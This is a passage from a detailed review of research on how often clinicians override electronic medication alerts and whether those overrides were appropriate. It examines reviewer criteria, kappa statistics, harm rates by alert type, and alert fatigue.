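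Many of the allergy overrides did point to bad alerts. In 30 of the 40 appropriate overrides, the patient had already tolerated the drug, and in five the software had matched the wrong ingredient. One patient's reaction to seafood had been recorded as an iodine allergy, which triggered an alert about amiodarone, a heart drug that contains iodine. The doctors' label was useful for these alerts, although they corrected only one of the allergy records during the patient's stay in intensive care.

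The interaction result needs more caution. Reviewers called an allergy override inappropriate only if it met four conditions, but an interaction override had to meet only one. Almost any genuine interaction meets that condition, because it disregards how small the risk is. The paper acknowledges that few interaction alerts could count as inaccurate on this basis. It gives the example of an alert about an antacid taken by mouth with ciprofloxacin given into a vein, which would count as inaccurate because the antacid reduces absorption of the antibiotic only when the patient swallows both.

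Most of the 15 overrides concerned drugs that can prolong the QT interval, the time the heart takes to reset electrically after each beat. A long QT interval can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. The risk depends on factors such as the patient's electrolytes and how many QT-prolonging drugs the patient takes. Intensive care staff monitor patients closely, so a doctor might reasonably give two of these drugs together and watch the heart tracing. Under the criterion, that override would still be wrong, simply because a risk existed.

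In the 15 cases, the doctors used "Inaccurate warning" for alerts that described real interactions, but this does not establish that the doctors should have withheld the drugs. Nobody interviewed the prescribers, and some may have meant that the alert was not useful for a patient they were already monitoring.

Reviewers using a different criterion could have reached a considerably different appropriateness rate, the study's main figure, from the same charts and doctors' decisions. If they had accepted close monitoring as a justification and found it in all 15 cases, the rate would have been 76 out of 93, or 82 percent. They could also have applied the stricter standard to allergies and counted any risk of a reaction. A patient who has tolerated a drug before may still have some small risk, so the reviewers would probably have rejected the 30 overrides that rested on prior tolerance, which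 would have made the rate 31 out of 93, or 33 percent.

Poly and colleagues list an appropriateness rate of 82 percent for interaction overrides in another intensive care study, which ran in the same six units from July 2016 to April 2017. Most of its interaction alerts also concerned QT risk, but its criteria included the patient's QT measurement before treatment. The criteria explain only part of the gap between zero and 82 percent. The second study included overrides whatever reason the doctor gave, and doctors who choose "Inaccurate warning" may be an unusual group. Still, a reader who saw only the two percentages could easily conclude that the doctors in the first study were reckless.

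### What reviewers can miss

A reviewer reads the chart later than the doctor did, when it also records the rest of the patient's stay. If the patient came to no harm, the override may look safer than it was, and if she became ill, the warning may look more obvious than it was. Reviewers can also supply reasons that the doctor never had. In the primary care study, prescribers chose "Other" without explanation for 80 overrides, and the reviewing pharmacist found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of them. The prescribers may have had good reasons and not typed them, but it is also possible that someone who searches a long medical record for a justification will usually find one.

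Missing information in the chart tends to make an override look less justified than it was. The doctor may have known about a test at another hospital or agreed on a plan with the patient by phone. Alsaidan and colleagues note that their reviewers could not consider anything missing from the electronic record. Hindsight can have the opposite effect and make a bad override look appropriate, so it is hard to tell which way a study's overall rate of appropriate overrides is biased.

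Reviewers of overrides also judge the alert already knowing what the doctor decided. Some may defer to a colleague who saw the patient, while others may suspect that the doctor ignored a warning. The reviewers in the kidney study knew they might be looking at frequent overriders, though they did not know any individual's override rate. Reviewers could judge the alert before seeing the response, but if the sample contains only overrides, they can infer what the response was.

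With such a sample, reviewers also cannot check whether their criteria distinguish good decisions from bad ones. Alsaidan and colleagues could not examine accepted alerts because the hospitals' reports gave no details of them. If the Brigham researchers had applied their interaction criterion to accepted alerts, they would probably have found a real risk behind nearly all of them too. The criterion would then have shown which interactions were real, but not much about the doctors' judgment.

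### What a high kappa shows

Researchers often present a high kappa as evidence that their verdicts are sound. In the “Inaccurate warning” study, the two reviewers agreed on 94 percent of cases. If each called 66 percent of overrides appropriate, they would agree by chance on 0.66² + 0.34², or about 55 percent. Kappa is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.94 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55), or 0.87, which matches the published figure.

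That is strong agreement, but it shows only that two people applied the same rules in the same way. This is easier with a blunt rule. If reviewers must count any risk, however rare, they have almost nothing to disagree about when a chart contains a known interaction. Having them judge whether the monitoring was close enough would probably lower kappa, although it might describe good care better. Alsaidan and colleagues, who weighed each patient's clinical situation, had a kappa of 0.71 for the overrides in their pilot sample.

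The way researchers develop criteria also raises kappa. The clinicians in the kidney study revised their criteria until they agreed on more than 90 percent of the trial cases, and the final kappa was 0.93. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguity, but because the clinicians kept revising until they agreed, their high agreement is not independent support for the criteria. If all six clinicians shared a mistaken view about a drug, the revisions would not have exposed it.

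In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, reviewers agreed closely (kappa ranged from 0.79 to 0.97), but the share of drug interaction alert overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95 percent. The hospitals, drugs and doctors also differed, so differences in criteria cannot explain all of that spread. Even so, close agreement among reviewers within a study does not make its results comparable with those of other studies.

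A published kappa is also worth checking against the paper's other figures. *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose‑Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides* (Wong, Rehr and colleagues, 2018) reports a kappa of 0.87 and agreement of 88 percent. With only two possible verdicts, 88 percent agreement cannot produce a kappa above about 0.76. Because the reviewers called 89 percent of the overrides appropriate, the kappa would more likely be around 0.4. The published figure may describe agreement on something more detailed, such as which criterion applied to each case.

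### Fixed criteria and blinded harm review

In several of the studies, adjudicators addressed some of these objections by settling the criteria before judging the cases, so a reviewer could not invent a standard to suit a particular doctor or outcome. Anyone who disagrees with a published criterion can also work out how a different one would change the result, as with the 15 interactions, which they could not do if an expert had given an opinion without explaining it.

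Researchers can also check separately whether patients were harmed. Wong and colleagues did this for 1,418 overrides of high-dose alerts in the Brigham's intensive care units. One reviewer summarized the relevant notes and laboratory results for patients who had received the drug. Two others then decided whether the patient had suffered an *adverse drug event*, an injury caused by the use of a medicine. They did not know whether the override had been judged appropriate, so that judgment could not influence their decision.

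The harm reviewers identified 11 adverse drug events, ten of which followed overrides that the other reviewers had judged appropriate. One patient became lethargic on the same dose of alprazolam, a sedative, that she had been taking at home. A reasonable override can still end badly, and these results suggest that the appropriateness reviewers did not simply judge overrides by their outcomes. However, the appropriateness reviewers were not blinded when they made their judgments, and the harm reviewers depended on what the first person put in the summary.

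Rates of patient harm could in principle show whether the criteria identify dangerous decisions. Among overrides that led to a dose, an adverse drug event followed 1.3 percent of the appropriate ones and 5 percent of the inappropriate ones, a difference Wong and colleagues report as statistically significant. But only 20 inappropriate overrides led to a dose, so the 5 percent represents a single patient. If the 11 events had been distributed at random among all 811 overrides that led to a dose, the chance of at least one occurring in the inappropriate group would have been about one in four.

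Finding no harm is weak evidence as well. In their earlier comparison of the Brigham's two record systems, Wong and colleagues found no adverse drug events after 43 overrides of the most serious interaction alerts. Reviewers could call all 43 overrides inappropriate if they counted any risk, or harmless if they looked only at outcomes. With so few cases, the true rate of injury could be as high as about 7 percent.

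## What reviews of overridden medication alerts found

The broadest review of whether overrides were appropriate, by Poly and colleagues in 2020, covers 23 studies of medication alerts. Clinicians in these studies overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate. The 29.4 percent figure comes from alerts in the study of outpatients with poor kidney function, and the 100 percent figure comes from outpatient alerts about severe drug allergies.

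The table lists the ranges by alert type. *Geriatric* alerts warn that a drug is risky for an older patient, and *renal* alerts warn that a drug or dose is unsuitable for a patient whose kidneys work poorly.

| Alert type | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate (review's summary) | Overrides judged appropriate (individual studies in the review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% | 83–100% |
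| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Geriatric | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% | 14.3–57% |
| Renal | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% | 12–87.5% |

The last two columns differ because the review's summary does not always match its own list of results. In that list, 63.4 percent is one hospital's override rate for allergy alerts, and 95 percent is another's for interaction alerts. Neither study has an appropriateness rate, so the summary probably includes these figures in its appropriateness ranges by mistake. The zero for interactions is an actual appropriateness rate, but it comes from the 15 overrides in the "Inaccurate warning" study, where the reviewers counted any risk, however rare.

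The list gives an appropriateness rate for only 15 of the 23 studies, and David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital co-authored 12 of those 15. His involvement is no reason to doubt the results, but the studies share researchers, often share a record system and tend to build on one another's criteria. They therefore support a general pattern less strongly than 15 unconnected studies would.

### Alert types with similar override rates

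One study in the review covered outpatients between 2009 and 2011. Its results for three types of alert show that the override rate can be a poor guide to whether overrides are appropriate. Clinicians overrode 77.4 percent of allergy alerts, 78.0 percent of renal alerts and 79.0 percent of alerts about drugs unsuitable for the patient's age. Reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 39 percent of the age overrides and 12 percent of the renal ones.

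If the reviewed overrides were typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts shown and about 69 of every 100 renal alerts. But the overall override rates for the two types of alert differed by less than one percentage point.

Reviewers' verdicts can differ widely even when override rates are similar. In the same study, clinicians overrode 60.2 percent of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 12 percent of those overrides appropriate. Slight and colleagues, whose team included several of the same people, studied interaction alerts in primary care over the same three years. They also found an override rate of about 60 percent, but judged 68.2 percent of the overrides appropriate. They sampled only frequent overriders, which might have been expected to lower that figure. Differences in criteria and in the alerts chosen probably account for much of the gap.

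A third study, at the Brigham's 793-bed hospital, looked at inpatient alerts over three years. Clinicians there overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate across all the types they examined, but the share varied enormously:

| What the alert said | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Use a different drug because of the patient's kidney function | 2.2% |
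| Use a different drug because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Two drugs interact | 62.0% |
| Use the drug the hospital prefers to stock | 82.5% |
| The patient is allergic to the drug | 96.5% |
| The patient is already taking the same drug | 98% |

Poly and colleagues also list override rates for three of these types: 81.9 percent for allergy alerts, 68.2 percent for interaction alerts and 51.9 percent for duplicate-drug alerts. A hospital that looked for useless alerts by starting with the highest override rate would reach the duplicate-drug alerts last, although almost every override of them was justified. It would still have a reason to leave them until last, because clinicians accepted nearly half of them, and some of those accepted alerts may have prevented a double dose. The reviewers looked only at overrides, so they could not say how many did.

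The lowest override rate in the 2020 review by Poly and colleagues, 46.2 percent, also comes from this study. The study's summary gives 73.3 percent for the three alert types above. The lower figure may cover a wider set of alerts. If so, the review's range of override rates partly reflects which alerts each research team counted.

### Dose and renal alerts in intensive care

For the most detailed study in the review, a prospective one, researchers set out their plan and then collected new cases in six of the Brigham's intensive care units from July 2016 to April 2017. The units used the commercial record system that had replaced the hospital's own software. The alerts were all interruptive and came from a standard set of rules sold by First Databank.

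Over those months the system showed 24,231 dose, allergy, interaction, geriatric and renal alerts, and clinicians overrode 88.5 percent of them. The researchers used a six-month pilot to choose which kinds of alert to review within each type, based on how often the alerts appeared, how serious the possible harm was and their own clinical experience. They also excluded patients who went home within 24 hours of the override, since there would have been little time to see any harm. This left 2,448 overrides from 712 hospital stays.

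Two clinical pharmacists independently judged every override, using criteria that a group from several professions had written for each kind of alert. They considered whether the patient was receiving only comfort care, had taken the drug before, or took it regularly at home. Overall, they judged 81.6 percent of the overrides appropriate.

| Alert type | Override rate, all alerts of the type | Overrides reviewed | Judged appropriate |
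|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 96.8% | 41 | 43.9% |
| Renal | 97.1% | 303 | 87.5% |
| Interaction | 91.9% | 1,806 | 82.0% |
| Allergy | 83.6% | 277 | 83.4% |
| Geriatric | 2.3% | 21 | 14.3% |

Clinicians overrode dose alerts and renal alerts at almost the same rate, 96.8 and 97.1 percent, but the pharmacists judged 43.9 percent of the dose overrides appropriate and 87.5 percent of the renal ones. Even with only 41 dose overrides, the confidence interval for the dose figure is about 30 to 59 percent, well below the renal figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

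However, the comparison is weakened because the override rates in the table cover every alert of a type, while the pharmacists reviewed only the kinds that the researchers had selected. The 41 dose overrides reviewed concerned scheduled orders, and 31 of them were for benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, so these overrides may not resemble the other dose alerts that clinicians overrode.

A second study in the same units suggests that they did not. Wong and colleagues reviewed 1,418 overrides of high-dose alerts between September 2016 and April 2017. Clinicians had overridden 93.0 percent of these alerts, and the reviewers judged 88.8 percent of the overrides appropriate, twice the share in the prospective study. Many of the alerts were for doses that the hospital's own guidelines recommended. The reviewers approved 426 of the 429 overrides for continuous infusions, including all 262 for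 insulin.

The selection of drugs cannot explain the whole gap between 43.9 and 88.8 percent. Wong and colleagues judged all 70 overrides for the sedative lorazepam appropriate. In the prospective study, lorazepam accounted for 23 of the 41 dose overrides, but only 18 of the 41 were judged appropriate, so the pharmacists must have judged at least five lorazepam overrides inappropriate. They may have applied a stricter test. Eighteen of the 41 orders also had a *hold parameter*, an instruction not to give the drug if, for example, the patient's blood pressure falls too low. The match could be a coincidence, but it is consistent with the pharmacists judging an override appropriate only if the order had a hold parameter.

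So even in the same units, and with override rates of 90 percent or more, researchers could find that most dose alert overrides were justified or that most were not, depending on which alerts they chose and what they expected of the prescriber. The contrast between dose and renal alerts is still evidence against treating the override rate as an error rate, but 43.9 percent is not a reliable estimate for dose alerts in general.

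The overall figure of 81.6 percent has a similar limitation because interaction alerts made up almost three-quarters of the sample. Of those 1,806 overrides, 1,569 concerned drugs that can prolong the QT interval. If the five types counted equally, the overall share would be about 62 percent.

### Rules that missed the clinical detail

The individual cases show more clearly what was wrong with the alerts. Acetaminophen was the most common drug in the allergy overrides, with 99 overrides for patients whose recorded allergy matched the order. Only 10 of these patients were recorded as allergic to acetaminophen alone. The others were recorded as allergic to a combination product, such as acetaminophen with the opioid oxycodone, and the software could not determine which ingredient had caused the reaction.

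Some alerts warned about two blood thinners when a doctor was replacing one with the other, because the software treated the drug she was stopping as still active. Others warned about combining simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, with a medicine that slows its breakdown, even though guidelines allow the combination below a certain dose. These overrides were appropriate because the rules did not account for a relevant fact.

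The pharmacists approved 69 percent of the 29 overrides of potentially life-threatening allergy alerts, compared with 89 percent of overrides for other allergy matches. (These figures combine to about 87 percent, slightly more than the 83.4 percent reported for all allergy alerts.) Most overrides of allergy alerts were therefore sound, but clinicians had overridden about nine potentially life-threatening alerts without adequate reason.

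Geriatric alerts had by far the lowest override rate, 2.3 percent, and also the lowest share of appropriate overrides, 3 out of 21. The researchers suggest that these alerts were the most specific to the patient, so clinicians usually followed them and were usually wrong when they did not. That is plausible, but the low rate may also come from how the system recorded responses. The new system no longer logged most geriatric overrides, and Wong and colleagues found a geriatric override rate of 100 percent in that system in late 2015, based on only four overrides. A change from 100 to 2.3 percent on the same software is hard to attribute to the quality of the warnings.

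### Renal alerts before and after the change of system

An earlier study of the Brigham's intensive care units covered 2009 to 2011, when the hospital still used its own software. In that study, 27 percent of renal overrides were appropriate, compared with 87.5 percent later on the commercial system. Poly and colleagues give the override rates as 74.4 percent for the hospital's own software and 97.1 percent for the commercial system.

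| Renal alerts in intensive care | Old system, 2009–2011 | Commercial system, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 74.4% | 97.1% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 27% | 87.5% |
| Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | about 54 | about 12 |

The last row combines the first two and assumes that the reviewed overrides resembled the rest. The reviews suggest that clinicians made fewer bad decisions per kidney function alert, because overriding was justified for far more of the alerts. The override rate alone would suggest that they had become more careless. The higher rate did accompany worse alerts here, as people who use it to measure accuracy would expect. But the dose alerts on the new system had the same override rate without the same share of justified overrides.

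According to Wong and colleagues, the old software estimated how well the patient's kidneys cleared drugs, adjusted the default dose and notified the doctor of the change. The new software alerted the doctor that the order needed changing but did not suggest a dose. Unlike the old software, it also produced alerts about electrolytes, salts such as potassium and magnesium that intensive care staff often give to correct a low blood level. In late 2015, the ten most common renal overrides were all for intravenous electrolyte orders, most of which were single doses or followed a hospital protocol.

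Electrolytes made up 154 of the 303 renal overrides in the prospective study, but they do not explain the whole rise in appropriateness. Even if all 154 were appropriate, the pharmacists must have judged at least 111 of the other 149 appropriate, or 74 percent, which is still far above 27 percent. Another cause was that the rules took little account of whether the patient's kidneys were getting better or worse. Acute kidney injury caused 170 of the 303 alerts, and in 88 of those cases the injury was already improving.

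The 74.4 percent is uncertain because Wong and colleagues could not obtain a renal override rate for the old system in late 2011 to compare it with. The same list in the 2020 review gives an allergy override rate of 46.3 percent for the old system, whereas Wong and colleagues found 90.7 percent in the last quarter of 2011. The two studies presumably counted alerts or overrides differently. The rise in the renal override rate could therefore be larger or smaller than it appears, but this does not affect the change in appropriateness.

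Other studies of the old software also found that most overrides of renal alerts were inappropriate. Reviewers judged 29.4 percent of these overrides appropriate in *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* and 2.2 percent in the inpatient study. In the outpatient practices, clinicians who had triggered more than 20 renal alerts overrode 90.5 percent of them, while the others averaged 70 percent. But the heaviest overriders' decisions were only slightly less likely to be appropriate than their colleagues'.

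### Harm after overrides

The prospective study also tested whether patients were harmed more often after overrides the pharmacists had rejected. It followed the 1,636 overrides after which the patient received the drug. As in the high-dose study, the people who looked for adverse drug events did not know how the pharmacists had judged each override.

They found 56 events. The published rates are 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Poly and colleagues list the rates for each type of alert:

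| Alert type | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Geriatric | 11.1 | 0 |
| Renal | 30.8 | 0 |
| Plain average of the five | 16.5 | 2.74 |

The headline rates are the unweighted averages of the rates for the five alert types, so the geriatric alerts, with 21 reviewed overrides, count as much as the interaction alerts, with 1,806. The high renal rate raises the average a lot, but it could come from as few as 4 events after 13 overrides. The geriatric rate must be based on one or two patients.

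A pooled rate would instead divide all the events by all the overrides after which the patient received the drug. The published percentages and totals are not enough to calculate this rate exactly, but they imply roughly 13 or 14 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and between 1.5 and 2 per 100 appropriate ones. Both rates are lower than the published averages, although the contrast between them is at least as strong.

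The researchers also report that the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override, adjusting for age, sex and how ill the patient was. The odds ratio was 6.14, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.63 to 7.71. That interval looks too narrow, because with only 56 events the standard formula gives an interval at least as wide as 3.6 to 10.4. An increase in risk is still likely, but its size is much less certain than the published interval implies.

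It is also unclear how many of the events the drugs caused. The harm reviewers classed only four as definite, and the other 52 were possible, meaning they could have had another cause. Critical illness, for example, can also cause confusion. Three of the four definite events followed alerts that matched a recorded allergy, including reactions to the antibiotic vancomycin.

The most common event was a long QT interval, which accounted for 36 of the 56. The researchers counted any corrected QT interval above 500 milliseconds as an adverse drug event, even if the patient had no symptoms, and they acknowledge that others might not. The pharmacists' criteria for judging overrides also included the patient's QT interval before treatment. If that interval was already close to 500, the override was presumably more likely to be judged inappropriate and the patient more likely to exceed 500 afterwards,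 whatever effect the new drug had. Some of the link between inappropriate overrides and harm may therefore exist because the QT interval was used to judge both.

One event was life-threatening. A patient arrived with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds and was taking ritonavir, an antiviral drug, at home. Doctors gave quetiapine for agitation and overrode an alert about adding trazodone, a sedating antidepressant. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed the drugs' role as possible, since a person that ill might have had an arrest anyway. Still, interaction alerts are meant to prevent this kind of case. Clinicians overrode 91.9 percent of alerts of this type, and reviewers approved most of the overrides they examined.

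Patients with inappropriate overrides also spent an average of 2.25 more days in intensive care. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the data, and it cannot show that the overrides lengthened the stay. Patients who stay longer receive more drugs, which gives their doctors more chances to override an alert inappropriately.

The earlier intensive care study also found a higher risk of adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides. It identified even fewer events, seven among 366 sampled overrides that led to a dose.

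Rates based only on drugs that patients received can also leave out many inappropriate overrides. In the high-dose study, patients received the drug after 62.9 percent of appropriate overrides but only 12.6 percent of inappropriate ones. Wong and colleagues suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves caught many of the errors later. Fifteen of the overrides involved apparent typing errors, such as an extra zero at the end of a dose, so those alerts were right.

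The choice of denominator reverses the result in that study. Among overrides that led to a dose, adverse drug events were more common after inappropriate overrides. Among all overrides, an event followed 0.6 percent of the inappropriate ones (1 of 159) and 0.8 percent of the appropriate ones (10 of 1,259). The first comparison covers only patients who got the drug, while the second also includes orders that the hospital's other checks may have stopped. A hospital with good pharmacists could therefore have many inappropriate overrides but little resulting harm.

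### Two Saudi hospitals and the age of the evidence

Alsaidan and colleagues studied two Saudi hospitals with a different record system (Cerner) and partly local rules, which makes their results a useful check on the Brigham results. Clinicians there overrode 95.2 percent of 4.4 million alerts between June 2015 and December 2017. The reviewers' verdicts again varied widely by alert type.

| Alert type, Saudi hospitals | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate |
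|---|---|---|
| Dose | 97.8% | 32 of 36 (89%) |
| Interaction | 97.3% | 31 of 37 (84%) |
| Duplicate drug | 94.7% | 32 of 37 (86%) |
| Drug allergy | 91.3% | 23 of 37 (62%) |
| Egg allergy | 64.2% | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| New drug allergy | 49.3% | 16 of 37 (43%) |

Clinicians overrode drug allergy alerts much more often than egg allergy alerts, but a much smaller share of the drug allergy overrides were appropriate. Across the whole table, the override rate is at best a loose guide to the share of overrides that were appropriate. New drug allergy alerts had the lowest override rate and the lowest share of appropriate overrides, while egg allergy alerts had a fairly low override rate and the highest share of appropriate overrides.

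The allergy results also differ from those at the Brigham, where reviewers judged at least 83 percent of allergy overrides appropriate in every study. Drug allergy and new drug allergy alerts had the lowest shares of appropriate overrides at the Saudi hospitals. The Saudi samples are small, and the criteria and patients differed. But a hospital that relaxed its allergy alerts because of the Brigham figures, without reviewing its own overrides, could be removing warnings its doctors should follow.

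*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers a wider literature, published from 2015 to April 2023, and similarly concludes that the appropriateness of overrides depends largely on the type of alert. It also reports that positive predictive values varied tenfold and were higher when the alerts used data about the individual patient. The Brigham's renal alerts likewise became less useful when the hospital lost its local tailoring. The review rates as moderate the evidence that order-entry systems with decision support reduce medication errors, but most of the underlying studies had no control group. The estimates of benefit and the override rates come from different studies, so they cannot show whether hospitals with high override rates gain less from their alerts.

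None of this evidence is recent. The patient records in the Brigham studies end in April 2017, and those in the Saudi study end in December 2017. The newest records, from Park and colleagues' study of a Seoul emergency department, end in June 2020. All these studies examined alerts based on fixed rules, so the percentages may not apply to software that hospitals have since revised or replaced.

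## What moves the override rate besides accuracy

In the formula for the override rate, only the share of correct alerts (*p*) describes the accuracy of the software. The override rates among correct alerts (*a*) and wrong ones (*b*) describe how clinicians respond, and they can change with the number of alerts, the design of the screen or the effort an override takes.

In the earlier example of 100 alerts a week, doctors override 10 of the 20 correct alerts and 76 of the 80 wrong ones, for an override rate of 86 percent. If they became more tired and overrode 15 of the correct alerts instead of 10, the rate would rise to 91 percent, even though the alerts would be just as accurate.

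### Volume and repetition

Researchers usually explain high override rates by *alert fatigue*, a decline in attention to alerts after exposure to many unhelpful ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of how it arises. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive too much information and have too little time to pick out the useful alerts. The second is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as clinicians get used to it.

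The study covered 112 primary care clinicians in a network of health centers in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The alerts interrupted the clinicians. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians, using each one's acceptance rate as the outcome.

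Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30 percent lower acceptance rate (95 percent confidence interval, 18 to 40 percent). The reduction is relative, so a clinician who accepts 20 percent of her reminders would be expected to accept about 14 percent if she received one more per visit, raising her override rate from 80 to 86 percent. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year was not clearly associated with acceptance.

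Acceptance was also 10 percent lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders, with 16.5 percent at the lower quartile and 35.1 percent at the upper. By this estimate, acceptance would be about a third lower for a clinician at the upper quartile than for one at the lower.

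When clinicians respond to a repeated drug alert, they may often just be repeating their first decision. They overrode 99.9 percent of repeats when they had overridden the alert the first time, and 58.4 percent when they had accepted it.

Clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts, so any influence on acceptance was hard to detect. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent and physicians 0.2 percent. After adjustment for patient complexity and other factors, nurse practitioners were about 4.6 times as likely to accept a drug alert (confidence interval 1.7 to 12). Their override rates were 99.1 percent for nurse practitioners and 99.8 percent for physicians, so a manager watching the override rate could easily miss the difference.

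These results do not show whether volume and repetition raise *a*, *b* or both. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand, so they treated repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. They caution that they could not separate appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, so reducing overrides might not reduce the inappropriate ones. If repeats are wrong more often than first alerts, some of the lower acceptance reflects lower accuracy. Clinicians who receive many reminders may also have different patients from those who receive few. Patient differences that the data did not capture might explain the unexpected finding that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders.

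A smaller chart review of warfarin interaction alerts, which Ancker and colleagues cite, provides better evidence about *a*. Expert reviewers identified the inappropriate overrides, and the only factor associated with them was the number of noncritical alerts shown at the same time. This suggests that extra alerts can lead clinicians to dismiss warnings they should follow.

A hospital can sometimes get the same answer by arithmetic, without a chart review. In the example hospital, doctors already override 76 of the 80 wrong alerts, so they can override at most four more of those. If the override rate rose to 92 percent from 86 with the same alerts, doctors must be overriding at least two more of the correct ones. The hospital could conclude this only if it already knew *p* and *b*.

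### Could distrust track accuracy?

Ancker and colleagues mention *probability matching*, a mechanism that would make the override rate a good measure of accuracy. People who do this respond to a signal about as often as the signal is correct. Suppose doctors learn that 20 percent of alerts are correct and accept 20 percent of them, without being able to tell which are correct. Then *a* and *b* are both 80 percent, and the override rate equals the error rate of 80 percent.

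Exact matching does not fit the evidence well. The New York clinicians accepted fewer than 1 percent of drug alerts, so under exact matching fewer than 1 percent would have been correct, which is lower than any result Carli and colleagues listed. Clinicians would also need to learn which alerts had been right, and they rarely find out when an overridden alert causes no visible injury.

A looser and more plausible version is that clinicians who see many false alarms become less willing to act on any alert. If so, a fall in accuracy raises the override rate both by producing more wrong alerts and by leading clinicians to override more of the correct ones. The rate still moves in the expected direction, but the size of the change no longer shows how much accuracy fell. Clinicians may also remain distrustful for some time after the software improves.

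### Changes over time

If clinicians became desensitized, acceptance of a new alert should start high and then fall. Of the six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues had enough data to follow, only one showed this pattern, a 2012 reminder to give flu vaccines to patients over 65. The researchers think acceptance probably fell because patients who came later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. If so, the reminder had become less accurate even though its rule had not changed.

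Other studies do show doctors responding to alerts less over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which alerts asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell from about 50 to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. At Samsung Medical Center, where the alerts were passive and rule-based, Cha and colleagues found that the override rate began to rise more steeply after 12 months. They included only doctors who had prescribed in every month of the 18-month study. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the increase was between 1.5 and 9.3 points for the middle half of doctors.

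During that time, the hospital made only minor revisions and routine database updates to the record system and the alerts. Override rates rose more among trainees and junior specialists than among senior doctors, and more among doctors who received many alerts. Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use may have made doctors familiar with the system and tired of it.

Fatigue is a reasonable explanation, but alerts also became more frequent after the first year, so the doctors may have been responding to a different mix. The researchers did not assess whether any override was appropriate. The increase in the override rate could therefore reflect a higher *a*, a higher *b*, a lower *p* or some combination.

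Researchers have rarely defined alert fatigue precisely enough to measure it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a measurable definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the 22 reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

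Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. For correct alerts that clinicians should follow, such a fall means a rise in *a*. An override log alone is not enough to calculate this measure, and Ray and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Junior doctors' accounts suggest why a log is insufficient. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some described failing to notice alerts and others processing them superficially. Samsung's rule counts an alert that a doctor never saw as an override, just like one she considered and rejected.

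### The screen and the recipient

Design can change how many alerts clinicians accept, but reviews of design have to deal with incompatible counts. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 articles. Some researchers counted only what the prescriber clicked in the alert window. Others also searched the patient's chart for later changes, such as a lower dose. Three studies used both methods on their own alerts:

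| Study | Acceptance, clicks in the alert window | Acceptance, including later changes in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical medication orders | 26% | 41% |
| Drug allergy alerts | 40% | 66% |
| McCoy and colleagues' kidney alerts | 18% | 47% |

The first method misses doctors who close the alert and then follow its advice. The second can count changes that the doctor would have made anyway as responses to the alert. The alert's design also affects the first method. A button that lowers the dose from within the alert raises the count of accepted alerts even if doctors would otherwise have closed the alert and lowered the dose themselves.

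Hussain and colleagues therefore compared designs using only the 22 studies that searched the chart. Prescribers accepted an average of 38.7 percent of pop-up alerts and 61.6 percent of advice delivered in other ways, which only seven studies used. In four of the seven, the software alerted a pharmacist, who could then advise the prescriber. In two, prescribers received advice by fax or mail, and in one they started the check themselves.

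Hussain and colleagues suggest that prescribers may find a pharmacist's advice more polite, and that consulting a pharmacist fits the way hospitals already divide the work. Both would reduce *a*, and possibly *b* if prescribers also became more willing to follow wrong advice. They also suggest that pharmacists discard irrelevant alerts before contacting anyone. This would raise *p* for the advice that reaches the prescriber, so part of the difference may come from accuracy. The studies also covered different hospitals and alerts, and seven alternatives are too few to separate these explanations.

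*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* identified 75 factors in 60 articles, covering the software, the clinician, the patient, the setting and the drug. In one analysis of 50,788 interaction alerts, the odds of acceptance were 4.75 times as high when alerts had a better display, such as in color or shape. The odds also rose with the severity level shown in the alert.

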